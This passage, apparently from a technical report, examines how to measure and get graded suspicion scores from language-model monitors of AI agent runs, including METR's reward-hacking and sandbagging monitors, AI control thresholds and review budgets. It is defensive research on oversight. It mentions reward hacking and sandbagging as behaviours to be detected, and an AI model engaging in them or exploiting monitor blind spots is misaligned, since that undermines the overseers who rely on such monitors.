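The invented flag uses the threshold that gives the best balanced accuracy. A language model asked only for a yes or no may use a much worse one. Gulati and Wunder (2026), in *Auditing the Judge*, measured this effect in three open models with between 7 and 12 billion parameters. Each model solved school word problems from the GSM8K dataset and harder problems from the MATH dataset, then judged whether its own answers were correct. The task was checking mathematics rather than detecting misconduct, so a wrong answer corresponds to a harmful run.

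The researchers recorded the YES or NO verdict and the token probability from the same judgement. The token probability is the probability the model assigned to YES divided by the total it assigned to YES and NO. They also trained a probe, a small classifier that uses the model's internal activity during the judgement to predict whether the answer is right. The table gives the AUROC of all three.

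| Model | Problems | Verdict | Token probability | Probe |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 0.703 | 0.848 | 0.879 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 0.582 | 0.873 | 0.858 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 0.545 | 0.697 | 0.813 |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 0.602 | 0.822 | 0.914 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 0.614 | 0.848 | 0.888 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 0.522 | 0.696 | 0.865 |

The token probability had a higher AUROC than the verdict in all six cases, by 0.145 to 0.291. Because a verdict's AUROC is its balanced accuracy, we can use the formula for J to convert it into a difference in flag rates. Qwen's verdicts on GSM8K flagged wrong answers about 16 percentage points more often than right ones. For Llama on MATH, the difference was about 4 points. Someone who saw only Llama's verdicts would conclude that it could hardly judge its own work, but its token probabilities ranked a right answer above a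 wrong one about 70% of the time.

The probabilities themselves were nearly binary. For 1,260 of Qwen's 1,319 answers on GSM8K, the probability was within 0.02 of 0 or 1. Rounding to one decimal place would have left nearly all of them tied at 0 or 1 and lost most of the ranking.

Part of the gap comes from having only two outputs, and part from a badly placed boundary. The shape of the ROC plot gives a way to estimate the second part. Let J* be the highest value of J at any threshold. The whole curve then lies on or below the line TPR = FPR + J*, and it can't rise above 1. The area under that ceiling is 1 − (1 − J*)²/2, so

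J* ≥ 1 − √(2 × (1 − AUROC)).

For Qwen on GSM8K, an AUROC of 0.873 means J* is at least 0.496, so some threshold on the token probability must have a balanced accuracy of at least 0.748, compared with 0.582 for the verdict. At least 0.166 of the 0.291 gap therefore comes from a misplaced or noisy boundary, and a better yes/no rule could have recovered it. The same calculation shows the verdict fell short of the best threshold in all six cases, though for Gemma on GSM8K the guaranteed improvement is only about 0.02. Finding the better threshold requires the token probabilities and a set of labelled answers. Collot and colleagues advise keeping that set separate from the one used to evaluate the judge.

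Gulati and Wunder conclude that researchers who test a new probe by comparing its graded score with a language model's verdict credit the probe with a gain that comes from the output format. On GSM8K, the probe for Qwen, which reads the model's internal activity, had an AUROC 0.276 higher than the verdict's. Its AUROC was 0.015 lower than the token probability's, a difference too small to distinguish from zero.

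In the other five cases, the probe beat the token probability by 0.030 to 0.169. But comparing the probe with the verdict would have shown gains of 0.176 to 0.343, with at least half of each gain due to format. Gulati and Wunder therefore used the token probability as the baseline throughout and kept the verdict only as a diagnostic.

The lesson follows from the geometry of ROC curves, so it also applies to misconduct monitors. The size of the effect may differ, because these were small models checking their own mathematics. A larger model reading another agent's run might put its yes/no boundary in a better place, and its token probabilities might rank runs less well.

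### Why a high AUROC can go with poor detection

AUROC averages the TPR over every FPR from 0% to 100%, with equal weight. FPRs up to 1% therefore contribute at most 0.01 to the AUROC, even if an operator can't tolerate a higher one. Suppose 4% of benign runs involve routine work that a monitor always scores higher than real misconduct, and the monitor scores every harmful run higher than the other 96% of benign runs. Its AUROC is 0.96, but it catches no harmful runs at any threshold with an FPR below 4%.

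The invented example has a milder version of the problem. The score's AUROC exceeds the flag's by about 0.064, but only 0.011 of that comes from FPRs up to 5%. The other 0.053 comes from ordering the runs that the flag leaves unflagged, at FPRs above the operator's limit. At an FPR of 1%, the score raises detection from 15% to 55%, which could matter a great deal to a team with little time but adds little to the AUROC difference.

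Researchers can report a partial AUROC or the TPR at a fixed FPR instead. The table gives both for the example, assuming that an operator with only the flag moves along the straight lines by flagging at random.

| Measure | Score | Flag (threshold 3) | Random guessing |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| AUROC | 0.914 | 0.85 | 0.5 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR up to 20%, rescaled | 0.77 | 0.67 | 0.10 |
| Partial AUROC, FPR up to 5%, rescaled | 0.60 | 0.375 | 0.025 |
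| Partial AUROC, FPR up to 1%, rescaled | 0.40 | 0.075 | 0.005 |
| TPR at 5% FPR | 75% | 75% | 5% |
| TPR at 1% FPR | 55% | 15% | 1% |
| TPR at 0.1% FPR | 30% | 1.5% | 0.1% |

The flag and the score have similar full AUROCs, but over FPRs up to 1%, the score's partial AUROC is more than five times the flag's. Rescaled partial AUROCs depend heavily on where the range ends, so a value of 0.60 means little unless the FPR limit is reported with it. Because a partial AUROC averages the TPR over a range of FPRs, an operator who knows the threshold in advance learns more from the TPR at that threshold.

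METR's results on MALT show how the measures differ for real monitors. The best monitors had high AUROCs, 0.96 for reward hacking and 0.91 for sandbagging. At an FPR of 5%, or one false alarm per 20 benign runs, their TPRs were 0.87 and 0.78, so they missed 13% of the reward hacking and 22% of the sandbagging. METR chose 5% because that is roughly the share of runs its staff can review while preparing an evaluation report. A developer with many more runs per reviewer would need a lower FPR, at which both TPRs could be considerably lower.

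METR asked its monitors for a score from 0 to 10, but most rarely used the numbers in between. GPT-5, the best monitor, used them more often. A monitor that gives nearly every run a 0 or a 10 has a ROC curve much like a flag's. If 3% of benign runs score 10, even a threshold of 10 gives an FPR of 3%, and the only way to flag fewer runs is to choose randomly among the 10s. The way developers ask for the score therefore matters, because a monitor given a graded scale may not use the values in between.

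Two detectors can also have nearly equal AUROCs but catch different amounts of bad behavior at the FPR a developer would use. Belenky, Itria and Johns (2026), in *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection*, compared a small trained classifier with a language model that judged runs for reward hacking. The language model had a slightly higher AUROC (0.9510 against 0.9467), but at an FPR of 5% it caught 71.3% of the reward hacking, while the classifier caught 83.0%. A developer who picked the detector with the higher AUROC would have missed about 12 more of every 100 reward-hacking runs at that FPR.

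AI control experiments test whether safeguards work when developers don't trust the monitored model. They generally give each run a suspicion score, then choose a threshold that keeps the false positive rate or the amount of auditing at a tolerable level. The true positive rate at that threshold is the result that matters for the safeguard.

Measuring TPR at a low FPR requires many benign runs. METR reported its monitoring results on manually reviewed runs, of which 1,014 were benign. An FPR of 5% corresponds to about 51 of these runs, 1% to about 10, and 0.1% to one. A single unusual benign run could therefore greatly change the estimated TPR at 0.1% FPR. Even a monitor with no false alarms on all 1,014 runs could have a true FPR of up to about 0.3%, using a 95% confidence limit. MALT also has only about 100 examples of unprompted reward hacking, so a measured TPR of 0.87 could easily be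 six or seven percentage points too high or too low.

Two FPRs are comparable only if they come from similar collections of benign runs. METR's main figures compare each kind of misconduct with runs that contain no misconduct. When the researchers added runs with other kinds of misconduct and counted them as negatives, performance fell, especially for reward hacking, because the monitors tended to flag those runs too.

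A useful report of a scoring monitor therefore gives the TPR at several low FPRs, such as 0.1%, 1% and 5%, and the number of harmful and benign runs used to calculate these rates. Plotting the FPR on a logarithmic axis makes low FPRs easier to read, because 0.1% to 1% gets as much width as 10% to 100%. If developers also publish how many harmful and benign runs received each score, readers can calculate the whole curve and every measure in the table above. For a monitor that gives only a yes or no, the TPR and FPR are the whole result, and converting them to an AUROC loses information.

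## Getting a graded score from a language model

A developer who wants a flag from a language model can ask for a suspicion score and apply a threshold, or ask directly whether the run is dangerous. Applying a threshold doesn't affect the model's judgement, but the wording of a direct question can. The same model can give very different flags when asked "Is this run dangerous?" and "Could this run deserve a second look?", and an operator who dislikes the result can only reword the question and test it again.

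A yes/no answer also has a built-in threshold. Before a language model writes a token, it assigns a probability to every token it could write. If the software always picks the likelier of YES and NO, the threshold is the point where the two are equally likely. If the software picks at random according to the probabilities, as many systems do, the monitor can answer YES the first time it reads a run and NO the next. Methods for getting a graded score differ in how much of this probability distribution they keep.

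### Four methods and their costs

The simplest method is to ask for a number. Storf and colleagues started some of their monitors from a one-sentence prompt asking for a suspicion score between 1 and 10. This works with any model and takes one call per run. The software then has to find the number in the reply, but sometimes the model refuses or ignores the format and gives no number. Storf and colleagues recorded a 5 in those cases, which puts an ungraded run in the middle of the ranking whatever it contains. A threshold of 7 would not flag it, so an operator may prefer to list such runs separately.

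A second method asks the yes/no question but uses the token probability as the score, meaning YES's share of the combined probability of YES and NO. This also takes one call, but the provider has to reveal the probabilities. Gulati and Wunder tested whether it matters which tokens are counted. In Gemma 3's vocabulary, 765 tokens begin like NO, including those for "not" and "November", but counting all of them instead of only exact matches changed the AUROC by at most 0.0011. Commercial providers typically reveal probabilities for only the 20 most likely tokens, and imposing that limit changed the AUROC by less than 0.0001.

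The probabilities crowded near 0 and 1 in all three models, with between 68% and 96% of them within 0.02 of either end, depending on the model and the problems. Many were exactly equal, but no single tie covered more than a small part of the answers. Qwen2.5's 1,319 answers on GSM8K had 137 distinct values, and 58 answers shared the most common one. Only two answers were tied at the cut-off for reviewing the most doubtful 5%. Most of the ranking therefore survives if the software keeps all the decimals. Bunched values are less useful as a measure of degree. Girrbach, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information*, used language models to grade chatbot answers and found that the probability of YES correlated less well with reference grades than a written 1–10 grade did.

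Developers without access to token probabilities can ask the yes/no question several times and average the answers. If the model says YES with probability p, the average of k answers has an expected value of p and a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)/k). With five answers and p at 0.5, the standard deviation is 0.22, which is more than the 0.2 gap between neighbouring scores. Five answers also can't separate two runs whose p values are both near 0 or both near 1. For example, all five answers are YES 90% of the time when p is 0.98 and 99.5% of the time when p is 0.999.

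When a model answers immediately, averaging repeated answers takes many runs to estimate a number that the token probability gives directly. Averaging has an advantage when the model reasons before answering, because each repeat can follow a different line of reasoning, whereas a token probability read after one line of reasoning reflects only that line.

The last method asks for a grade and reads the probability of every grade g on the scale:

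mean grade = Σ g × P(g) / Σ P(g).

Suppose a monitor gives one run a 60% probability of a 3 and a 40% probability of a 2, and gives another run 60% on 3 and 40% on 5. The most likely grade is 3 for both, but the means are 2.6 and 3.8. In the invented example, both runs could be among the 420 that scored 3, and a reviewer could use the means to order them. Some models write 10 as the two tokens 1 and 0, so a naive program computing these means would count part of the probability of a 10 as a 1. A scale from 1 to 9 avoids this.

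| Method | Calls per run | Token probabilities needed | Possible scores | Main weakness |
|---|---:|---|---|---|
| Written number, 1–10 | 1 | No | 10 | Scores bunch and tie |
| Probability of YES | 1 | Yes | Nearly continuous | Values crowd towards 0 and 1 |
| Average of five yes/no answers | 5 | No | 6 | Cost, and no detail near the ends |
| Mean grade | 1 | Yes | Nearly continuous | Adds less after written reasoning |

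### Yes/no answers against a 1–10 scale

Storf and colleagues report the most direct test of these formats on misconduct monitors in an appendix to their paper. They used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the monitor and tested it on two sets of 1,000 artificial runs, with half of each set harmful. For the STRIDE set, a language model wrote each run in a single reply and revised it until it looked realistic. For the Gloom set, one model played the agent and another simulated the computer it was working on.

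| Monitor's output | Partial AUROC (FPR up to 20%) |
|---|---:|
| One yes/no answer | 0.269 |
| Average of five yes/no answers | 0.495 |
| One score from 1 to 10 | 0.905 |
| Random guessing | 0.1 |

A single score from 1 to 10 did far better than five yes/no answers and took a fifth as many calls, so Storf and colleagues chose the 1–10 scale for the rest of their work. For this test, they don't report confidence intervals or how many of the runs they used. If they used all 2,000, sampling error would be much too small to explain the differences.

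The measure itself is a bigger problem. A flag has only one point on the ROC plot, and Storf and colleagues don't report where it lay. Suppose its FPR was above 20%, outside the range that the partial AUROC covers. Within the range, the curve is then just a straight line from the bottom left corner, with a slope of TPR/FPR. The area under it up to 20% is a triangle, and dividing by 0.2 gives

partial AUROC = 0.1 × TPR / FPR.

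With a false positive rate above 20%, this value can't exceed 0.5 even if the flag catches every harmful run. Flags that behave very differently could all produce a value of 0.269, assuming the researchers joined the points with straight lines in the usual way.

| Possible FPR | TPR that gives 0.269 | Balanced accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 19% | 0.59 |
| 10% | 33% | 0.62 |
| 20% | 54% | 0.67 |
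| 30% | 81% | 0.75 |
| 36% | 97% | 0.80 |

If the yes/no monitor caught 97% of the harmful runs at an FPR of 36%, its judgement may have been no worse than the scoring monitor's, because a very good score with its threshold set too low would give much the same flag. In that case, the badly placed threshold and the straight line drawn to it would explain the whole gap. If the monitor caught 33% at an FPR of 10%, its judgement was clearly worse, because a score with a partial AUROC of 0.905 must catch at least 81% of harmful runs at that FPR.

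Part of the gap can't come from the number of levels in either case. The ceiling argument used for Gulati and Wunder's results works for a partial AUROC too, and here it gives the best J on the 1–10 scale as

J* ≥ 1 − √(0.4 × (1 − 0.905)) = 0.805.

A flag made with that threshold would have a partial AUROC of at least 0.51, so a better yes/no rule would remove at least 0.24 of the 0.636 difference between the yes/no answer and the 1–10 score. The rest could come from the missing levels or from an even worse boundary.

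The figure for five answers also suggests that the boundary mattered. It is 0.495, just below the limit for a curve with no usable threshold under 20% FPR. If the monitor had no usable threshold in that range, its strictest rule, five YES answers out of five, would have to catch 99% of harmful runs at an FPR of almost exactly 20% to produce this figure. More likely, requiring several YES answers gave the monitor at least one threshold inside the range.

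Two details of the set-up add some doubt. According to the appendix, the researchers suppressed the monitor's reasoning, but the prompts printed there include a request for a reasoning section, so it is unclear how much the monitor wrote before answering. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the STRIDE runs, so for half of the data the monitor was grading runs it had made up itself. The strong result for the 1–10 scale doesn't depend entirely on such data. Storf and colleagues tried combinations of prompts and models, and the 1–10 monitors they picked reached 0.853 and 0.866 on 7,500 runs in which agents worked in real software environments.

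The experiment is good evidence for asking a model like this for a number when false alarms have to be rare, but it doesn't reliably show how much information a well-chosen flag would lose. Reporting each format's TPR at the same few FPRs, along with the TPR and FPR of the yes/no answer itself, would have let readers assess the two questions separately.

### Why a 100-point scale may add little

Ten levels are much better than two, but asking a model for a hundred may not produce that many. When Storf and colleagues asked for a score from 1 to 100, the scores were multiples of five, which leaves about 20 levels.

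In a larger test, reported in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026), GPT-5 also used only about 20 different values on a scale from 0 to 100. It scored answers to 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Among pairs of answers to the same prompt, 66.5% had tied GPT-5 scores, although only 16.1% had tied reference scores.

GPT-5 could tell apart many answers that had received the same score. On 7,000 matched pairs, scoring the two answers separately produced a tie 59.8% of the time. When GPT-5 saw both answers together and had to say which was better, it declared a tie only 3.9% of the time. When the separate scores tied but the reference ranked one answer higher, the direct comparison was right 78.5% of the time.

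Direct comparison is impractical for a large batch, since the 10,100 runs in the invented example would make about 51 million pairs. A monitor could still use it to order a small group of tied runs, though these comparisons can also end in ties. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026), a study in which models judged how relevant passages were to search queries, reports ties in about 24% to 45% of direct comparisons, with more ties when the passages were closer in quality.

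Landesberg's 66.5% probably overstates the problem for monitors, because it covers only answers to the same prompt, while a monitor mostly ranks runs of different tasks. Differences between prompts accounted for 74% of the variance in GPT-5's scores, so answers to different prompts would tie less often.

Tie rates are also easy to miscalculate. One statistic subtracts the number of distinct scores from the number of items, then divides by the number of items. This measures how coarse the scale is. For the invented monitor, with five scores and 10,100 runs, it would give 99.95%, but only 11.3% of the harmful–benign pairs tie. *LLM-as-a-Judge Scores Are Unreliable Optimization Signals in Closed-Loop Table Recognition* (2026) corrects this statistic and counts pairs directly. On two collections of tables, 49.1% and 37.5% of pairs of different outputs tied. Even among pairs with a clear difference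 in accuracy, 42.2% and 23.6% tied.

Removing ties doesn't necessarily improve the ranking. Girrbach and colleagues had 12 models grade a preferred and a rejected answer to each of 5,000 prompts, once on a 1–5 scale and once on a 1–10 scale. They report how often the preferred answer scored higher and how often it scored at least as high. The difference between the two is the tie rate, and counting each tie as half correct gives an accuracy comparable to an AUROC.

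| Judge | Ties, 1–5 | Ties, 1–10 | Accuracy, 1–5 | Accuracy, 1–10 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama 3 70B | 42.5% | 27.1% | 71.4% | 74.8% |
| Phi-4 14B | 62.2% | 39.7% | 60.5% | 62.6% |
| Qwen2.5 70B | 51.8% | 44.2% | 61.6% | 61.0% |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 69.0% | 33.8% | 51.4% | 51.2% |

The longer scale reduced ties for all 12 models, but accuracy rose by an average of 0.6 percentage points, with changes ranging from −0.9 to +3.4. More levels help only if the model can correctly rank cases it would otherwise score the same. InternLM2.5's ties fell by half, for example, but the new distinctions were wrong about as often as they were right.

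A model's grades also vary when it grades the same answer repeatedly, which limits how fine a useful scale can be. Girrbach and colleagues collected ten grades for every answer, with some randomness in the model's choice of tokens. The most consistent models gave their most frequent grade 70% to 80% of the time, and the least consistent gave it 40% to 50% of the time. If a monitor's grade for the same run often changes by one step, a scale with smaller steps will mostly record that variation.

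Storf and colleagues, on the other hand, found that variation between repeated scores was small compared with the uncertainty that came from which runs were in the dataset. The two findings are compatible because small random changes in scores largely cancel out in a ROC curve based on thousands of runs, but can still change whether a single run near the threshold is flagged. With a threshold of 7, a run that gets a 6 on 60% of readings and a 7 on the other 40% may be flagged on one reading and not on the next.

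### Using the mean grade instead of the likeliest one

The mean grade avoids some of these limits because it doesn't depend on the model writing an unusual number. *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compared it with the most likely grade, which is what a model writes when the software always picks the most probable token. Four models judged pairs of chatbot answers, and people had already chosen the better answer in each pair. The mean was more accurate in 92 of 120 comparisons across models, prompts and types of question.

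When the models graded each answer separately from 1 to 9 without reasoning first, using the mean grade instead of the likeliest one raised GPT-4o's accuracy on the RewardBench collection from 84.0% to 88.0%. Accuracy for Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model, rose from 72.2% to 79.3%. Nearly all of the gain came from breaking ties, which earn half credit. Llama's likeliest grades tied on 35% of the pairs, and the mean was higher for the better answer in 69% of those. This accounts for 6.7 of the 7.1 percentage points Llama gained. For GPT-4o, ties account for about 3.7 of the 4.0 points.

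The researchers then tried 99 grades instead of 9.

| Model and method | Ties with 9 grades | Ties with 99 grades |
|---|---:|---:|
| GPT-4o, likeliest grade | 17% | 20% |
| GPT-4o, mean rounded to a whole grade | 16% | 3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, likeliest grade | 35% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, mean rounded to a whole grade | 26% | 7% |

GPT-4o's written grades tied slightly more often on the longer, 99-point scale, but ties in the rounded mean almost disappeared. The longer scale can therefore be worth using if the software reads the whole distribution, even when it barely improves the written grade.

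*TrustJudge*, a separate project by Wang, Song and colleagues (2025), combined the two ideas. It prompts the judge for a grade on a longer scale, such as 100 points, takes the mean and converts it back to the original 5-point range. With Llama 3.1 70B as the judge, conflicts between the scores and the judge's direct comparisons fell from 23.32% to 14.89%. Some of that improvement follows from how a conflict is defined. A tied score counts as a conflict whenever the direct comparison has a winner, so breaking the tie in that winner's favor removes the conflict even if the judge's preference was mistaken.

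Girrbach and colleagues also found that the mean grade and the probability of YES usually matched or beat a written 1–10 grade on pairs of answers, by up to 5 percentage points on average. Neither method worked with Prometheus, a model trained specifically as a judge, because it didn't follow the new prompts. Other specialised monitors may also be able to produce a score only in the format they learned.

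A mean can also hide differences between runs. A run that is certain to get a 4 has the same mean as one with a 25% chance of a 1 and a 75% chance of a 5, but a reviewer looking for the worst cases would probably open the uncertain one first. Wang, Zhang and Choi tested a version that lowers an answer's score when some of the probability is on bad grades. It raised accuracy by 0.4 points for GPT-4o and 0.6 for Llama. A monitor could do the equivalent by raising a run's score when some of the probability is on very suspicious grades, but these gains are small and come from judging chatbot answers.

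None of these methods guarantees calibration. Landesberg asked GPT-5 to write down the probability that one answer was better than another. The written probabilities were off by 0.12 on average, compared with 0.27 for token probabilities. An operator might therefore use token probabilities to rank runs but still need labelled runs to learn what a value of 0.9 means.

### What written reasoning does to the distribution

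Many monitors write out their reasoning before they give a score. Wang, Zhang and Choi found that this narrows the distribution over grades. On RewardBench, with grades rescaled to 0–1, the average standard deviation fell from 0.103 without reasoning to 0.039 with it for GPT-4o, and from 0.101 to 0.060 for Llama. On the 1–9 scale, GPT-4o's fell from about 0.8 of a grade to 0.3.

They attribute this to the model committing to one line of reasoning, which then determines the grade. Any doubt about whether to take that line is gone by the time the model reaches the grade. A token probability of 0.99 after a page of argument may therefore mean only that the argument clearly supports one grade, even though another argument written from the same record might have supported a different one.

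In 30 of 40 comparisons that used mean grades, accuracy was higher without reasoning. The benefit was largest for small models. Llama's accuracy rose from 72.7% to 79.3% when it graded without reasoning, while GPT-4o's rose only from 87.4% to 88.0%. When the most likely grade was used instead of the mean, GPT-4o did slightly better with reasoning, at 85.1% against 84.0%. Whether to have the model reason therefore depends partly on whether the software will use the distribution of grades or just a single grade.

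Reasoning may matter more for monitoring than for judging chatbot answers, because the decisive command can be buried in a long record. Anthropic added a second-stage classifier that reasons at length, and the system then raised far fewer false alarms but missed more harmful actions. Storf and colleagues trained one monitor, Kimi K2.6, on labelled runs and compared it with and without reasoning. Its partial AUROC was 0.903 with reasoning and 0.902 without. The comparison covers only one model, with a single training run for the version without reasoning, and it measures only the written score.

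An operator who wants both reasoning and a wide distribution of scores can average several reasoned scores, though this takes several calls. Asking for the score first and the explanation afterwards takes less compute and still gives reviewers something to read, but the explanation can't improve the score because the model has already given it.

Training can remove even more of the gradation in a monitor's scores than reasoning does. Storf and colleagues trained Kimi K2.6 on 2,000 runs, with a target score of 1 for every benign run and 10 for every harmful one. At a low learning rate, which changes the model only a little at each step, the monitor still ranked runs well. At high rates it learned to write only 1 and 10, so its scores were equivalent to a yes/no flag. The researchers suggest training with softer targets that leave room for scores in between, but they haven't tested this.

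## Choosing which runs to review when time is limited

A review team with limited hours can read only some of the runs. Its best plan is to sort them by suspicion score, start at the top and stop when time runs out. If several runs tie at the stopping point, the team can only choose among them at random. The same procedure works with a flag, but a flag is a score with only two values, so it sorts the runs into two very large ties, the flagged runs and the unflagged runs.

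Gulati and Wunder give a formula for the expected result when the stopping point falls inside a tie:

harmful runs found = W + j × w/n.

Here W is the number of harmful runs in the groups the team reads completely, j is the number of reviews left when it reaches the tied group, and w of the n runs in that group are harmful.

Suppose the team in the invented example can read 100 of the 10,100 runs. With the scores, it reads all 40 runs that scored 5 and finds 30 harmful ones. It then reads 60 of the 115 runs that scored 4, chosen at random, and can expect to find 60 × 25/115, or about 13 more, for a total of 43. With only the flag, it reads 100 of the 575 flagged runs at random and can expect to find 100 × 75/575, or about 13 harmful runs. Because the selections are random, the team would usually find between 39 and 47 harmful runs with the scores and between 7 and 19 with the flag.

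A monitor could also report three labels: low for scores of 1 and 2, medium for 3, and high for 4 and 5. There are 155 high runs, of which 55 are harmful, so reviewing 100 of them at random would find about 35 harmful runs. The third label therefore recovers three quarters of the harmful runs that reviewers would miss by using a yes/no flag instead of the score. The table gives the expected number of harmful runs found for several review budgets.

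| Reviews | Flag | Three labels | Five scores |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 40 | 5 | 14 | 30 |
| 100 | 13 | 35 | 43 |
| 200 | 26 | 57 | 57 |
| 575 | 75 | 75 | 75 |
| 2,000 | 79 | 79 | 89 |

With 200 reviews, the three labels work as well as the scores, because the team reads every high run and then some of the medium runs, which all have the same score. With exactly 575 reviews, the flag is enough, because the team can read every flagged run. With 2,000 reviews, the team has 1,425 left after reading the flagged runs. If it has the scores, it can use these on the runs that scored 2, where it finds 14 more harmful runs. If it has only the flag or the three labels, it must choose from all 9,525 unflagged runs, and it finds about 4.

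Merging scores therefore loses nothing unless the team stops partway through a merged group, and the best place to divide the labels depends on how many runs the team can review. If the labels separated 5 from 4 and merged everything below, the team would find 43 harmful runs in 100 reviews, as many as with the full scores. But in 575 reviews it would find only 57, compared with 75 using the flag.

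### Why only the order matters

Applying a strictly increasing function to the scores doesn't change which runs the team selects, because the runs stay in the same order. The team could replace the scores 1 to 5 with the probabilities of harm, from 0.12% to 75%, or with the logarithms of those probabilities, and still read the same 100 runs. Gulati and Wunder report no calibration measure for this reason. Rounding can change the selection because it can create ties, such as when probabilities of 0.98 and 0.999 both become 1.

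A fixed number of reviews also removes the need to decide how much worse a missed harmful run is than a wasted review. *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation* (2025) shows this with a short calculation. Let a wasted review cost c and a missed harmful run cost 1 − c. If the team makes K reviews and finds TP of the P harmful runs, the total cost is

c(K − TP) + (1 − c)(P − TP) = cK + (1 − c)P − TP.

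Only TP depends on the monitor. In the example, switching from the flag to the scores lowers the cost by 30 units for any value of c, so cautious and tolerant operators would both choose the scores. They would make the same choice if they compared the share of reviews that find harm or recall, the share of harmful runs that the team finds, because both increase with TP.

The calculation assumes that all harmful runs are equally bad. If they aren't, the team should sort by expected damage, and a run with a 20% chance of a deleted database may come before one with a 75% chance of a trivial breach. A ranking also isn't enough if the team can stop once another review isn't worth the time, because the team needs the actual probability of harm to decide when to stop.

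### The harm left in the unread runs

Recall describes what the team finds. An operator may care more about residual risk, which is the share of unread runs that are harmful. If the team reads a share b of all N runs, it leaves N(1 − b) unread. These contain N × base rate × (1 − recall) harmful runs, so

residual risk = base rate × (1 − recall)/(1 − b).

In the example, 100 reviews guided by the scores leave 57 harmful runs among 10,000 unread ones, a residual risk of 0.57%. With the flag, the residual risk is 0.87%, compared with a base rate of 0.99% before any review. Using the scores instead of the flag more than triples the number of harmful runs found but reduces residual risk by only 0.3 percentage points, because few runs were harmful to begin with. For a given base rate and number of reviews, either figure determines the other, so they describe the same improvement.

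The same gain in recall reduces residual risk much more in collections of runs where harm is common. An operator can therefore use residual risk to judge which of two monitors is better only if both were used on the same runs with the same budget.

### AUROC as an average over review budgets

Gulati and Wunder also show how recall at one budget relates to the AUROC. If a team could review any share of the runs from 0% to 100%, with every share counted equally, then

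average recall = base rate/2 + (1 − base rate) × AUROC.

To see why, let π be the base rate and m the share of runs that the team reviews. Then

m = π × TPR + (1 − π) × FPR,

because the reviewed runs consist of some harmful ones and some benign ones. Recall is the TPR at that point in the ranking. Averaged over the harmful runs as the budget grows, the TPR is one half, because it rises evenly from 0 to 1. Averaged over the benign runs, it is the AUROC by definition. Weighting the two averages by π and 1 − π gives the formula.

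For the invented monitor, average recall is 91% with the scores and 85% with the flag. That difference of 6 percentage points obscures the 30-point gap at 100 reviews. Budgets up to 5% account for only a twentieth of the average. If one monitor found 40 percentage points more of the harm than another at every budget in that range, its average would be only 2 points higher, and slightly lower recall at larger budgets would cancel that lead.

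Drug researchers faced this problem long before language models, because they use software to rank large collections of chemical compounds and then test only the most promising in the laboratory. *A desirability-based multi objective approach for the virtual screening discovery*, a paper on drugs for gastric cancer, uses an equivalent formula linking the ROC area to recall averaged over the ranking. Zhao, Hevener and colleagues (2009), in *A statistical framework to evaluate virtual screening*, object that ROC curves don't address "early recognition", or success at the very top of the list.

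*Confidence limits, error bars and method comparison in molecular modeling* defends the AUROC, arguing that it is a better guide to early performance than measures designed for that purpose because it uses all the data and so is less noisy. But that claim is about averages over many test systems, and the paper accepts that a single AUROC can mislead. A developer choosing one monitor for one kind of work has only one case, not many to average over. The noise is still a good reason to report confidence intervals alongside recall at a small review budget.

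Average precision is a compromise for teams that don't yet know how many runs they can review. It is based on reviewing runs from most to least suspicious. Each harmful run reached gives a value, the share of runs reviewed so far that were harmful, and average precision is the mean of those values. *Threshold-free Evaluation of Medical Tests for Classification and Prediction* (2013) shows that average precision gives more weight than the AUROC to performance near the top of the ranking.

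### Two scores compared at a 5% budget

Gulati and Wunder tested how the judge's token probability compares with the probe that reads the model's internal activity when only a few answers can be reviewed. They used each score to select the 5% of a model's mathematics answers that it ranked as most likely to be wrong.

Reviewing K runs can catch at most K errors, so recall has a ceiling below 1 when errors outnumber reviews. *Machine learning for journal entry testing* (2026), a paper on finding irregular accounting entries, gives an example with 336 anomalies and 100 reviews, where a recall of 0.29 is almost the maximum. The table includes the ceiling for each of Gulati and Wunder's tests, calculated from the number of errors and reviews.

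| Model | Problems | Recall, token probability | Recall, probe | Highest possible recall |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma 3 12B | GSM8K | 26.3% | 48.7% | 82.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | GSM8K | 30.8% | 40.2% | 61.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GSM8K | 12.0% | 22.7% | 27.9% |
| Gemma 3 12B | MATH | 20.0% | 25.4% | 27.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | MATH | 15.7% | 17.0% | 18.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH | 8.0% | 10.1% | 10.1% |

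The probe found more errors in all six tests. For Llama on MATH, nearly every answer the probe selected was wrong, so no other score could have done noticeably better with so few reviews. Recall was low there because about half of Llama's answers were wrong, many more than could be reviewed.

Qwen on GSM8K is the clearest example of two scores with similar AUROCs leading reviewers to different numbers of errors. Using the probe to choose 66 answers for review caught 43 of the 107 wrong answers, while using the token probability caught 33. Average precision did reflect the difference, at 0.538 for the probe and 0.419 for the token probability. Residual risk was 0.80 percentage points lower with the probe, but the size of this gain is uncertain because it comes from so few errors (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 1.52).

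Residual risk also depends on the base rate of errors. On GSM8K, the probe raised recall by 22.5 points for Gemma and 10.7 points for Llama, but residual risk fell by 1.44 points for Gemma and 2.01 points for Llama, because Llama made about three times as many errors.

A result at 5% may not hold when a different share of answers is reviewed. At 10%, the probe's advantage was statistically clear in four of the six tests. At 20%, it had almost disappeared for Gemma and Qwen on GSM8K. The probe also needs thousands of labelled answers from the task it will be used on. When the researchers trained it on one collection and used it on the other, it had a lower AUROC than the token probability in five of six cases, although other settings also changed.

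These results compare an internal probe with a continuous score from the judge. They don't compare a score with a flag, and Gulati and Wunder don't report how many errors a team would find by reviewing 5% of answers using the YES or NO verdict. The verdict's AUROC does set a limit. For Qwen on GSM8K, it implies a J (TPR minus FPR) of 0.164. A flag with that J is most useful for a 5% budget if it flags exactly 5% of answers, and its recall is then

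0.05 + (1 − 0.081) × 0.164 = 0.20,

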